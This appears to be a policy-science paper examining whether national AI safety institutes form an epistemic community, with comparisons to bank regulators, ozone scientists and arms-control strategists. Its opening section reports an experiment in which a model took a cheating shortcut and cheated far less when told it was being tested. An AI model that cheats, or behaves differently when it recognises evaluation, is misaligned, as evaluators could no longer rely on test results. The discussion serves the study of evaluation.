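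A small experiment suggests how much a model's awareness that it is being tested can change a result. The blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But if the effect is general, two equally careful institutes could report cheating rates 27 points apart, nearly three times the largest gap between institutes in the pilot, because one of them had built an environment that looked more like a test.

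Awareness also weakens the main reason for wanting comparable results. Scientists trust a finding more when separate teams reproduce it, because the teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake. If a model recognizes every team's tests as tests, the teams may all make the same mistake. Ten institutes could follow the Network's guide, get matching results and still be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

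This problem affects some results less than others. A model that completes a difficult attack is capable of it, whatever it believed about the situation, but a model that fails may have held back. Bad behavior is likewise more informative than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Members of an epistemic community would need a rule like this to interpret one another's results, but so far it is the advice of one institute's researchers.

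They would also need to know whether a model behaves the same when it sees signs of a test and when it does not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) includes early tests of whether models can tell evaluation from deployment. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. Without that access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Developers decide who gets this access to closed models, so some members could accept the same standard as the others but be unable to apply it.

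## Do they pursue a common policy project?

Haas's fourth criterion is a common policy project, meaning the practices and aims to which members apply their expertise. Evaluators who agree on how to test a model may still disagree about what governments should do with the results. The Network's members could share any of three projects: better measurement of AI systems, wider and earlier access to models, and rules that tie decisions about a model to its test results. Better measurement places little burden on developers. Wider access means letting outsiders examine a product before its release, and binding rules could keep that product off the market.

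### Better measurement

All ten members support better measurement, at least officially. After the members met in Seoul in July 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that trust in AI and its adoption "hinge on a shared understanding" of why AI systems behave as they do. It expected that agreement among the institutes would make evaluations easier to compare.

Some members have gone further. Canada's institute argued for "maximum transparency" about an evaluation's purpose and methods. It would withhold only details that could help attackers or contaminate later tests, such as test questions about weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute.

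The United States has its own reasons for taking part. NIST announced in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for approaches to evaluation that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". These aims need not conflict. Reliable tests are useful both to an American official who wants US products to sell abroad and to a British one who fears losing control of AI. This probably explains why the members could agree on measurement, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence of what else they want.

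Still, the members do more than exchange information. Their guide recommends the same practices to outside evaluators in every member country, which is roughly what a policy project requires. But it contains no recommendations for governments, and no ministry has to change a law or a decision about a model because of it.

### Access before release

UK AISI built its work around early access to models, but that access is not guaranteed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. They cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after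 17 days.

The White House treated early access as a national advantage. Evaluators with a common project would be more likely to want several competent teams to test each model. The request came from above CAISI's staff, so it isn't evidence of what they wanted. It is evidence that the two governments disagreed about access only two months after their institutes had tested a model together.

British ministers want access to continue. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) argued that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" developing AI to assess its risks. He put UK AISI's technical staff at more than 100. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A member with a small budget may find it more realistic to rely on British tests than to negotiate with developers, though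 it would then also depend on Britain's access.

The EU AI Office has less need to campaign for access because the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. No joint demand for access by the ten members is on record, and their guide mostly covers what evaluators should do once they have a model to test.

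### Rules that depend on test results

The EU AI Office's evaluations can already lead to enforcement. The AI Act lets the office evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission, of which the office is part, may then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The office's experts can investigate and propose a penalty, but the Commission decides whether to impose it.

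In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped instead to establish best practice with them that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It set out to identify the practices and controls that developers most urgently needed.

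CAISI's job is likewise to help industry write voluntary standards. The US government has not published its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what would happen after a bad result.

In Britain, the call for binding rules came from legislators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's deployment. The committee praised UK AISI but noted that it "is not a regulator". It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about safety. Two weeks later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the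 government would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

UK AISI's disclaimer is weak evidence of what its staff believe, because the institute is part of a ministry and could hardly campaign for a law that its ministers had not proposed. Its staff may recommend binding rules in private. But a policy project has to be visible in what members advocate, and the British and European positions on binding rules differ.

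The table below sets out where the members stand. A dash means that the Network's announcements give no position.

| Member | Better measurement | Wider or earlier access | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Coordinates the Network and shares its tools | Depends on developers' goodwill | "Not seeking to mandate requirements" |
| CAISI | Wants "gold-standard measurement science" | Has voluntary agreements with developers | Helps industry write voluntary standards |
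| EU AI Office | Joined the consensus and the joint cyber tests | Has a legal route to access | Can evaluate models; the Commission can restrict them and fine developers |
| Canada | Wants "maximum transparency", with exceptions | — | — |
| France | Wants each test to inform a decision | — | — |
| Singapore | Wants realistic tests of complete systems | — | — |
| Australia, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Joined the consensus | — | — |

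### Did the evaluators shape Britain's plans?

In autumn 2026 Britain announced a series of AI initiatives in which UK AISI has a large role. The order of events helps show whether the institute inspired them or was only carrying them out.

UK AISI's evidence reached Parliament before Britain's diplomacy began. On September 7, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also described the summer's incidents, in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. On September 22, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The same day, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he planned to broker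 a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

The institute published its paper on best practice three weeks after the speech and presented it as part of delivering Burnham's commitment. So the prime minister had set the public goal, and the experts were working out how to reach it. They may have advised him privately before the speech, but the published record doesn't establish that.

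The day after the paper appeared, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will:

- develop compatible security standards and look for areas where common international ones are needed;
- share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports;
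- hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

One would expect evaluators to ask for the technical exchanges. Staff exchanges would also create ties between institutes, and there is little evidence of such ties so far. But the Cabinet Office and a minister announced the partnership, and they did not credit either institute with the idea. Britain's agreement with Australia, however, was between the two countries' institutes and covered only evaluation practice and research. Two agreements are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the view that the evaluators' own project is measurement and that ministers add the other policy goals.

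Burnham's largest proposal is the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on AI that he hopes to conclude during the G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public, for instance in medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

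Independent checks would require access to models, which UK AISI now gets as a favor, so the Compact could lead governments to expect that access. The institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This gives it an opportunity to influence policy, because governments often negotiate from the first text they receive. Its influence will still depend on states that it doesn't advise. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. China is not in the Network, and CAISI uses its place there to advocate for American interests.

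### A policy nobody had asked for

Cross's first indication is a new initiative beyond the experts' mandate. The strongest candidate is the warning about AI that improves itself, which Burnham put at the center of his case for the Compact.

In a letter dated November 29, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, which The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports. They added that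 companies were already using AI to develop new models.

The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and that nations must agree that humans will always keep control. He cited his conversations with the institute and asked it to publish the letter. This resembles Haas's account of influence, in which experts explain a problem and ministers then describe their country's interest in the same terms. The letter is also more persuasive as expert advice than a request for more testing would have been, because the institute's directors described the limits of safety techniques that the institute itself works on.

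There are several reasons to doubt that the evaluators put the policy on the agenda:

- Burnham had been planning a global agreement for at least two months before the letter.
- Other leaders had already taken up the subject of control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations on September 21.
- Burnham had other sources. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and he credited the leaders of AI companies as well as the institute.
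- Briefing the prime minister is within UK AISI's mandate. On its website, the AI Security Institute describes one of its aims as "to shape global policymaking on this issue".
- The letter came from one institute, while Cross's indication concerns what a group achieves together.

The letter probably made an existing plan more urgent and directed attention to self-improving AI. This influence falls short of what Cross describes. The judgment would change with evidence that the institute had proposed a global agreement before September, or if standards for the Miami meeting went further than ministers had asked.

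The Network's best candidate for a common policy project is its guide for outside evaluators, which all ten members endorsed. But the guide gave at least two governments something they already wanted. By 2025, the British government had a plan to professionalize the market for independent AI testing, and the US Commerce Secretary had told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring AI systems.

### A tool or a goal?

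A skeptic could say that the evaluators are united by a tool rather than a shared goal, which would make them an instrument constituency. Some of their conduct fits this description. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its Engineering Playbook, it suggested that other organizations could use the design to build "their own AISI". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's testing software, and suggest it could become the industry standard.

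Many people also have an economic interest in more testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the worldwide market for AI assurance, which includes evaluation, could reach $276 billion by 2030, and they say AI assurance has created 12,500 jobs in Britain. The stated reasons for evaluation have shifted from safety to security, innovation and adoption, but evaluation has remained. Piross counts a solution that outlasts its original problem among the most distinctive signs of an instrument constituency.

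One reply is that making AI measurable is itself a policy goal. A government can't set a limit on a dangerous capability, or check a developer's claim to have stayed below it, unless experts agree on how to measure that capability. Measurement can also shift power, because a developer is no longer the only judge of its own product if outsiders can repeat its tests. Even the EU's legal powers would be hard to use if the AI Office could not defend its results against a company's experts.

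The reply refutes the claim that evaluators have no goal at all. Public health officials who persuaded governments to count deaths in the same way would have changed policy, even if they disagreed about which disease to fight first. UK AISI also promotes more than evaluation. Its October paper covers controls that developers should adopt while building a model, and its directors' letter discusses at length problems that no current technique can solve. An institute committed only to evaluation would have less reason to draw attention to either.

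But the reply works less well for the Network as a whole, because its members want measurement for different purposes. UK AISI wants to keep advanced AI under control, CAISI wants to promote American innovation, and the EU AI Office wants to enforce a law. The members share a project in Haas's sense, since they press for the same practices in several countries, but that project is limited.

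## Can government officials form such a community, or does it lie outside government?

The Network's members agree fairly well on how to measure AI models but much less on what governments should do with the results. This may be because they are civil servants who answer to different governments. People in that position may be unable to form an epistemic community, whatever they privately believe.

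Haas allows members of an epistemic community to hold government posts, and Cross sees this as an advantage because experts inside a government can easily reach its decision-makers. Governments often bring the experts together, but she thinks a committee becomes a community only through its members' own initiative. She later studied two expert bodies that did not become communities.

### Two expert bodies that stayed bureaucracies

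Both are European Union bodies that deal with security, a field in which Cross had already identified several epistemic communities in Brussels. So the subject alone can't explain why none formed in either body.

The European Defence Agency, founded in 2004, helps EU members develop and share military equipment. When Cross studied it, its roughly 130 professionals, hired on merit, dealt with about 4,000 defense specialists from the member states. The agency's staff arranged the specialists' meetings, told each government what the others were doing and kept agreed projects moving. But they did not try to persuade governments to go beyond what they were already comfortable with. National ministers usually spoke more strongly in favor of a common European defense than the agency's own officials did, the opposite of what one would expect if the experts were leading.

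The EU Intelligence Analysis Centre employed about 80 people to write assessments of terrorism and foreign crises. Most of its analysts were on loan from national intelligence services and had not worked together before. Governments gave the center intelligence voluntarily, and each could specify who else might see it under an "originator principle". The analysts wanted to do their existing work better, not to change the direction of policy. Cross concludes that they belonged to a transgovernmental network. They met colleagues through groups such as the Eurosint Forum, where about 400 members got to know each other and compared working practices but avoided confidential subjects.

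Cross draws one hypothesis from each case. The first is that experts are less likely to form a community if they work in a formal hierarchy with a limited mandate. The second is that they are less likely to form one if their profession values secrecy, because people who guard their knowledge from colleagues can hardly deliberate with them.

Officials with a limited mandate can still form a community. The EU's Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper) consists of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. It was originally meant only to prepare ministers' meetings, but it came to make many of the decisions itself. Cross attributes this partly to its flat structure, in which the ambassadors are equals who each represent one state. Their governments can punish them for ignoring instructions, but the ambassadors tend to persuade those governments of the benefits of acting together.

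Coreper also qualifies the secrecy hypothesis. Diplomats keep secrets too, but they know when to share them with one another, and doing so builds trust. Secrecy may therefore do little harm to a community if its members keep secrets only from the public, but may prevent one from forming if colleagues keep them from each other.

Cross calls these cases illustrative, and they don't cleanly separate the two causes. The intelligence center was formal and restrictive as well as secretive, and defense specialists also guard their technology. The hypotheses are most useful as a guide to what to look for among AI evaluators.

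### Hierarchy at home, equality abroad

In their own governments, the evaluators work in hierarchies. According to the OECD, Canada's institute is part of the country's department for innovation, science and economic development and has three core activities: evaluating models, developing test methods and coordinating with other countries. CAISI and the EU AI Office also belong to larger government bodies.

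Their mandates vary in breadth. The Canadian AI Safety Institute carries out projects that support its government's priorities, but it also has a research program run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. One of UK AISI's aims is to shape global policy, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that ministers would have to widen its remit before it could help private testing companies become trusted suppliers.

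In relations between countries, the Network looks more like Coreper than like the defense agency. Each member has one seat, and none has authority over the others. But Coreper's ambassadors live in the same city and meet every week, whereas the Network's recorded meetings are months apart. The Network's members are also less equal in practice than they are formally, since only some ran models in the joint tests. Hierarchy probably limits evaluators more when they try to persuade their own ministers than when they talk to each other.

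### What the evaluators keep from each other

Cross listed computer experts, along with spies and inventors, among the professions that value secrecy. AI evaluators have several reasons for it.

Some of their work involves state secrets. An evaluator may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, and colleagues without a security clearance cannot join that discussion. Britain and Canada plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes only four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States). Clearances need not prevent a community, since the EU's military representatives also handle secrets and Cross cites them as an example of strong cohesion. But clearances may produce a smaller community within the Network, whose members can discuss the worst dangers with each other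 but not with the other six.

Developers' secrets also divide the members. A company that lets an institute test an unreleased model reveals information its competitors would like to have, and it will expect the institute to keep that information confidential. The public knows little about the terms of these agreements, but they are probably one reason UK AISI publishes few detailed evaluations. The arrangement resembles the intelligence center's originator principle, except that a company rather than a government decides who may see the material. Institutes in other countries, such as Japan or Kenya, can't discuss results that the company doesn't let them see.

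Even advocates of sharing have accepted some of this inequality. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) noted that the British and US institutes were unusual in having frontier AI companies in their jurisdictions. Thurnherr argued that both institutes would benefit from sharing certain kinds of information with the Network, but that they should withhold others and decide some cases individually.

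Companies can also withdraw voluntary access, as UK AISI learned in autumn 2026. An institute that fears losing access has a reason to soften its findings, or at least to deliver them privately. There is no public evidence that UK AISI has done so, and in October it published an unflattering analysis of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But self-censorship is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

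### What they share

In other respects AI evaluators are much more open than intelligence analysts. UK AISI gives away Inspect and other tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that firms using Inspect could recruit from a pool of people already trained on it. The Network publishes its guide to automated evaluations, so anyone can examine and criticize its methods.

A skeptic could answer that the intelligence analysts shared their methods too. They discussed how to use public sources while protecting what their services knew, and Cross still classified them as a transgovernmental network. The same label would fit evaluators if they exchange methods but not findings.

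The comparison is not exact, because method makes up much more of an evaluator's expertise than of an intelligence analyst's. Evaluators can agree on what makes a test valid, which is one of Haas's criteria, without revealing anyone's secrets. It is harder to agree on how dangerous the models are without revealing secrets, because evaluators need to compare results. So far, members agree most about measurement, which they discuss openly, and less about danger. That fits this explanation, but differences between their governments could have produced the same pattern.

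The members' fullest statement on disclosure is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026). The institute recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should learn why and how the evaluators tested a model, which version and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and what ties the evaluators have to the developer. Governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

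The Canadian institute names the Network's members among those who could securely receive methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and considers them well placed to hold test questions that developers never see. Evaluators who followed this advice would behave like Cross's diplomats, keeping secrets from the public and the companies but sharing them with colleagues.

The Canadian institute doesn't include a developer's commercial interests among its reasons for withholding details, so by its standard, embarrassment to a developer doesn't justify withholding a result. But the institute doesn't explain what evaluators should do if an access agreement forbids them to share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" that takes into account both commercial confidentiality and dangerous information. The Network's members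 are not required to follow either proposal.

The table below compares the Network with the bodies Cross studied.

| Body | Structure | Mandate | Sharing among colleagues | Epistemic community? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Agency | Formal hierarchy | Limited to coordination | Supplies governments with information about each other | No |
| EU Intelligence Analysis Centre | Less hierarchical, but formal and restrictive | Analysis for EU decision-makers | Working practices, but little confidential material | No |
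| Coreper | Ambassadors of equal standing | Originally limited to preparing meetings | Frank discussion, including some secrets | Yes |
| The Network | Equal members, each in a national hierarchy | Varies by country | Methods widely; results unevenly | Unsettled |

### How bank regulators converged without a community

Officials can agree on a demanding international standard without forming an epistemic community. Bank regulators did so in the Basel Accord of 1988, which set a minimum for the capital of international banks. Capital is mainly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do.

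Under the Accord, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Regulators gave each type of asset a weight according to its risk. Suppose a bank had lent $100 million to companies, weighted at 100%, and $100 million to banks in rich countries, weighted at 20%. Its risk-weighted assets would be $120 million ($100 million plus $20 million), and it would need $9.6 million of capital. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning paid-up shares and disclosed reserves.

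The regulators had much in common before they agreed on this rule. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after bank failures in Germany and the United States. Several people sat on two or three of the committees then working on bank capital. The central bankers also shared a causal belief. *Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992) recounts that in the early 1980s they agreed that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe. But they did not at first agree on what to do about it.

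Much of the pressure for a common rule came from politics. In 1983, during the Latin American debt crisis, the US Congress demanded a review of capital requirements for large American banks. It also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, because it feared that American banks would otherwise be at a disadvantage to competitors such as Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital. The next year Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suggested a minimum capital ratio of 5% to the other central bank governors, who rejected it.

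In January 1987 the United States and Britain bypassed the Basel Committee and announced their own agreement, which they extended to Japan later that year. The committee sped up its negotiations in response and agreed on a common framework in December. Kapstein attributes the result to American and British power combined with the two countries' shared purpose, and he does not claim that the central bankers were an epistemic community.

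Bargaining also shaped much of the Accord's detail. Regulators considered capital ratios of 10% and 9% before settling on 8%, and most banks already had between 7% and 10%. The definition of capital allowed for national traditions, such as British banks' use of subordinated debt (loans repaid only after other creditors have been paid) and Swiss banks' hidden reserves. If the regulators had shared validity criteria, they would probably have defined capital mainly by its ability to absorb losses.

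But the experts did contribute the method of weighting assets by risk, which Amrein traces to earlier work in national and European committees. Power seems to have determined whether and when governments agreed, and the experts' work shaped what they agreed to. Haas draws a similar lesson from the special issue's study of postwar economic planning, in which expert networks influenced the form of particular policies.

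The Network's guide, which rests largely on American and British work, could have come about in much the same way. The bank regulators had a common document and a few people who knew each other, so having both doesn't show that a community exists.

In the 1980s, fear of foreign competition gave American politicians a reason to want strict rules for everyone. CAISI is also concerned about foreign competition, but it favors voluntary standards, which makes it harder for the evaluators to repeat the regulators' success.

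Still, officials can have lasting effects without being an epistemic community. The European Community largely wrote the Basel rules into its law in 1989. *Architects of stability?* (2006), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, credits banking supervisors with "undeniable – and even unexpected – achievements", though it considers their cooperation unfinished.

### The AI safety movement and the AI profession

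Even if the officials alone look more like bank regulators than like an epistemic community, they may still belong to a wider one. Researchers who study the culture of AI safety argue that a wider community already exists among people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) and risks to humanity's survival.

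On this account, the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, pick up the community's ideas on a forum and then take a job at an AI company. Members carry these ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. Haas describes a similar process by which experts' beliefs become established in institutions.

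However, this account uses a looser definition than Haas's. It requires shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, but not a common policy project. People in the AI safety movement disagree about policy. Some want companies to stop building more powerful models, while others work at those companies because they think doing so makes the models safer. The movement may give evaluators motives and colleagues, but it is too divided to count as an epistemic community on Haas's terms. Working for a government evaluator also does not show that someone belongs to the movement.

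In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) drew the boundary even wider to include AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, mainly in the United States and Europe. Belfield cited what they had achieved together as evidence. By 2020, some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter about weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military program, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

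Belfield argued that AI researchers met five conditions that Cross had drawn from earlier studies of influential communities:

- The issue was both uncertain and politically prominent.
- The researchers had access to decision-makers.
- They could support their case with respected data, and their aims were compatible with existing institutions.
- They entered the debate early, while it was still fairly technical.
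- They were credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield expected their opportunity to shrink as the subject became less new and more political, and left open whether they would stay united.

These conditions help predict whether a community will be persuasive, but they don't establish that one exists. Belfield asserted that AI researchers shared causal beliefs and standards of validity, but didn't test the claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found little engagement between AI ethics and AI safety research, which counts against it. A whole profession is also too broad to be an epistemic community.

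Belfield's second explanation for the researchers' success was that skilled AI researchers were scarce, so companies could not easily ignore a threat to leave. That would explain Google's decision even if the staff's authority as experts played no part. An evaluator's influence on a government must rest on something else, because a minister can usually replace an official more easily than Google could replace 3,000 employees.

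### Evaluators inside and outside government

A more plausible candidate would be the people who specialize in testing frontier models, whether they work for an institute, a nonprofit, a university or a developer. This group is smaller than the AI profession but extends beyond the ten government bodies.

Some of them have moved between these employers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR, before joining the US institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with drawing leading technical staff into government even though it pays less than private companies.

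Government bodies and nonprofits also share methods. The Network's guide refers readers to METR and RAND for advice it does not include, and nonprofits use UK AISI's tools.

This wider group seems to meet Haas's criteria better than the officials alone. Its members outside government can advocate policies that civil servants cannot, as the signatories of the open letter on embedding evaluators did. They can also revise their views in public, as METR's Luca Righetti did after the biology trial with 153 novices. The government evaluators would be one part of the community, with access to ministers that the others lack. The 1992 study of trade in services described a similar mixture of officials and outsiders.

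A few well-known careers can't show how most evaluators think, and shared methods don't distinguish an epistemic community from an ordinary profession. There is also some doubt about how well researchers in this area check each other's work. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, including three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim.

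Ten papers are a small sample, and only Navaie coded them, but the result suggests that independent checking is uncommon. The Network's first joint test, in which three institutes checked each other's work, met a higher standard. Officials may therefore contribute the means to check one another's results, as well as access to ministers.

### Narrow membership and dependence on companies

Critics can object that such a community would draw too many of its members from a small circle in Britain and the United States. Many people in that circle knew each other before they became evaluators and share a concern about catastrophic risks, so their agreement might only reflect who was hired.

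One reply is that every epistemic community is selective, since Haas's definition requires recognized expertise. Outsiders can also check much of the work. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still establish whether a model was trained on the test questions. This reply is good on questions of method but weaker on what to test, because that choice depends partly on values. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has given much attention to bias, for example, and a more varied group might have done so. The Network's wider membership helps only if all its members can influence the choice of tests.

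A more serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Developers decide who gets early access to their models, used to employ some of the leading evaluators, and may hire others. They also pay for some of the research, including part of the biology trial.

Defenders can point to safeguards, such as denying funders any say in a trial's design. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose their ties to developers so that readers can allow for possible bias. Former employees can also be better critics of a company because they know where its weaknesses are likely to be.

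These safeguards protect a study under way, but they can't ensure that a developer will permit the next one. Government evaluators have an advantage over nonprofits because taxpayers fund them, though they answer to ministers who may want good relations with AI companies. Nonprofits can speak more freely about governments, but they may need a developer's money as well as access to its models.

The EU AI Office's legal powers over access will make it possible to compare its findings with those of evaluators who depend on developers' goodwill. If its experts regularly publish harsher findings about the same models, that would suggest that this dependence has affected what the other evaluators say.

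## When have expert communities shaped international policy?

Governments may follow the AI evaluators' advice whether or not the evaluators form an epistemic community. The institutes are too new for anyone to predict their influence from their own record, but four earlier groups of experts have longer records: Mediterranean marine scientists, ozone researchers, American nuclear strategists, and the seismologists who designed a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban. The seismologists are the closest parallel, because governments appointed them and they ran joint tests for years before treaty negotiations began.

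### The Mediterranean: experts who gained power from a plan

By the early 1970s, marine scientists and environmental officials in several Mediterranean countries were worried about pollution in the sea. They believed it came from rivers, farms, cities and factories as well as ships, so governments would have to control many sources at once. In 1975 the coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, which the UN Environment Programme coordinated.

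Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, found that the Mediterranean Action Plan empowered experts, who then redirected their governments toward new objectives. Joint research brought the experts money, equipment and standing at home. Algeria at first suspected that pollution control would hold back its industry, but it came to support the plan. National policies grew more alike, and in 1980 the coastal states signed an agreement on pollution from land.

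UN funding and the value of clean beaches to tourism may explain part of this change. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous, and similar policies do not guarantee cleaner water.

The case still counts against the view that government-backed experts can only carry out what their governments already want. AI evaluators also depend on governments for their budgets and standing. But a Mediterranean ministry could regulate the factories on its own coast, whereas few members of the Network have a leading AI developer within their borders.

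### The ozone layer: consensus or framing?

The ozone experts included atmospheric scientists and officials at the UN Environment Programme and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their central causal belief dated from 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, release ozone-destroying chlorine high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer is invisible and miles above the ground, so ministers depended on experts to learn whether it was in danger.

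Members of the community held posts in the US agencies that shaped the American position, and the UN agency took their case to other governments. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out. Haas credits the experts with framing the problem and identifying specific policies for governments to adopt.

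The political scientist Karen Litfin disputed this account in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). When governments negotiated the protocol, scientists did not yet agree on what had caused the Antarctic ozone loss, and their models predicted only modest losses elsewhere. Litfin argued that how people framed the science mattered more than consensus. "Knowledge brokers", who translated research for officials, emphasized how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere over decades. This made early cuts look prudent even though the size of the damage was uncertain.

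Another possible explanation is commercial interest. American companies faced pressure for controls at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, before the final negotiations.

Haas and Litfin disagree less than they seem to, since some of the brokers were officials whom Haas counts as members of the community. For AI evaluation, though, Litfin's criticism implies that agreement among the ten institutes may matter less than whether someone can turn their results into a measure that ministers understand. UK AISI's estimate of how fast the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete is doubling may be such a measure, since a minister has already cited it to Parliament. A simple measure can persuade people before experts agree on what it implies, so its success would not be evidence of consensus.

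### American strategists and the ABM Treaty

In the late 1950s and the 1960s, American physicists, economists and political scientists developed a theory of nuclear arms control. They had to reason from models instead of experience because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. They reached the counterintuitive conclusion that missile defenses could make both countries less safe. If a country defended itself against missiles, its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defense, and in a crisis each side would have more reason to strike first.

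In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces how such ideas became policy. The US government chose the experts' theory as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders resisted at first, and at a summit in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument against missile defenses. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each.

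Adler describes the strategists as several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. This suggests that experts can be influential if they agree on the question before the government, even if they disagree on much else. Belfield noted in 2020 that some scholars doubted whether experts on military AI were coherent enough to match the ABM group's influence. Adler's finding makes that doubt less serious, because the ABM group was not very coherent either.

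Both governments also had other reasons to limit missile defenses, which were expensive and might not have worked. The US Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system in 1969. These reasons might lead a country to stop building defenses, but they don't explain why two rivals would promise each other to remain vulnerable. The experts' theory probably explains the form of the agreement better than its timing.

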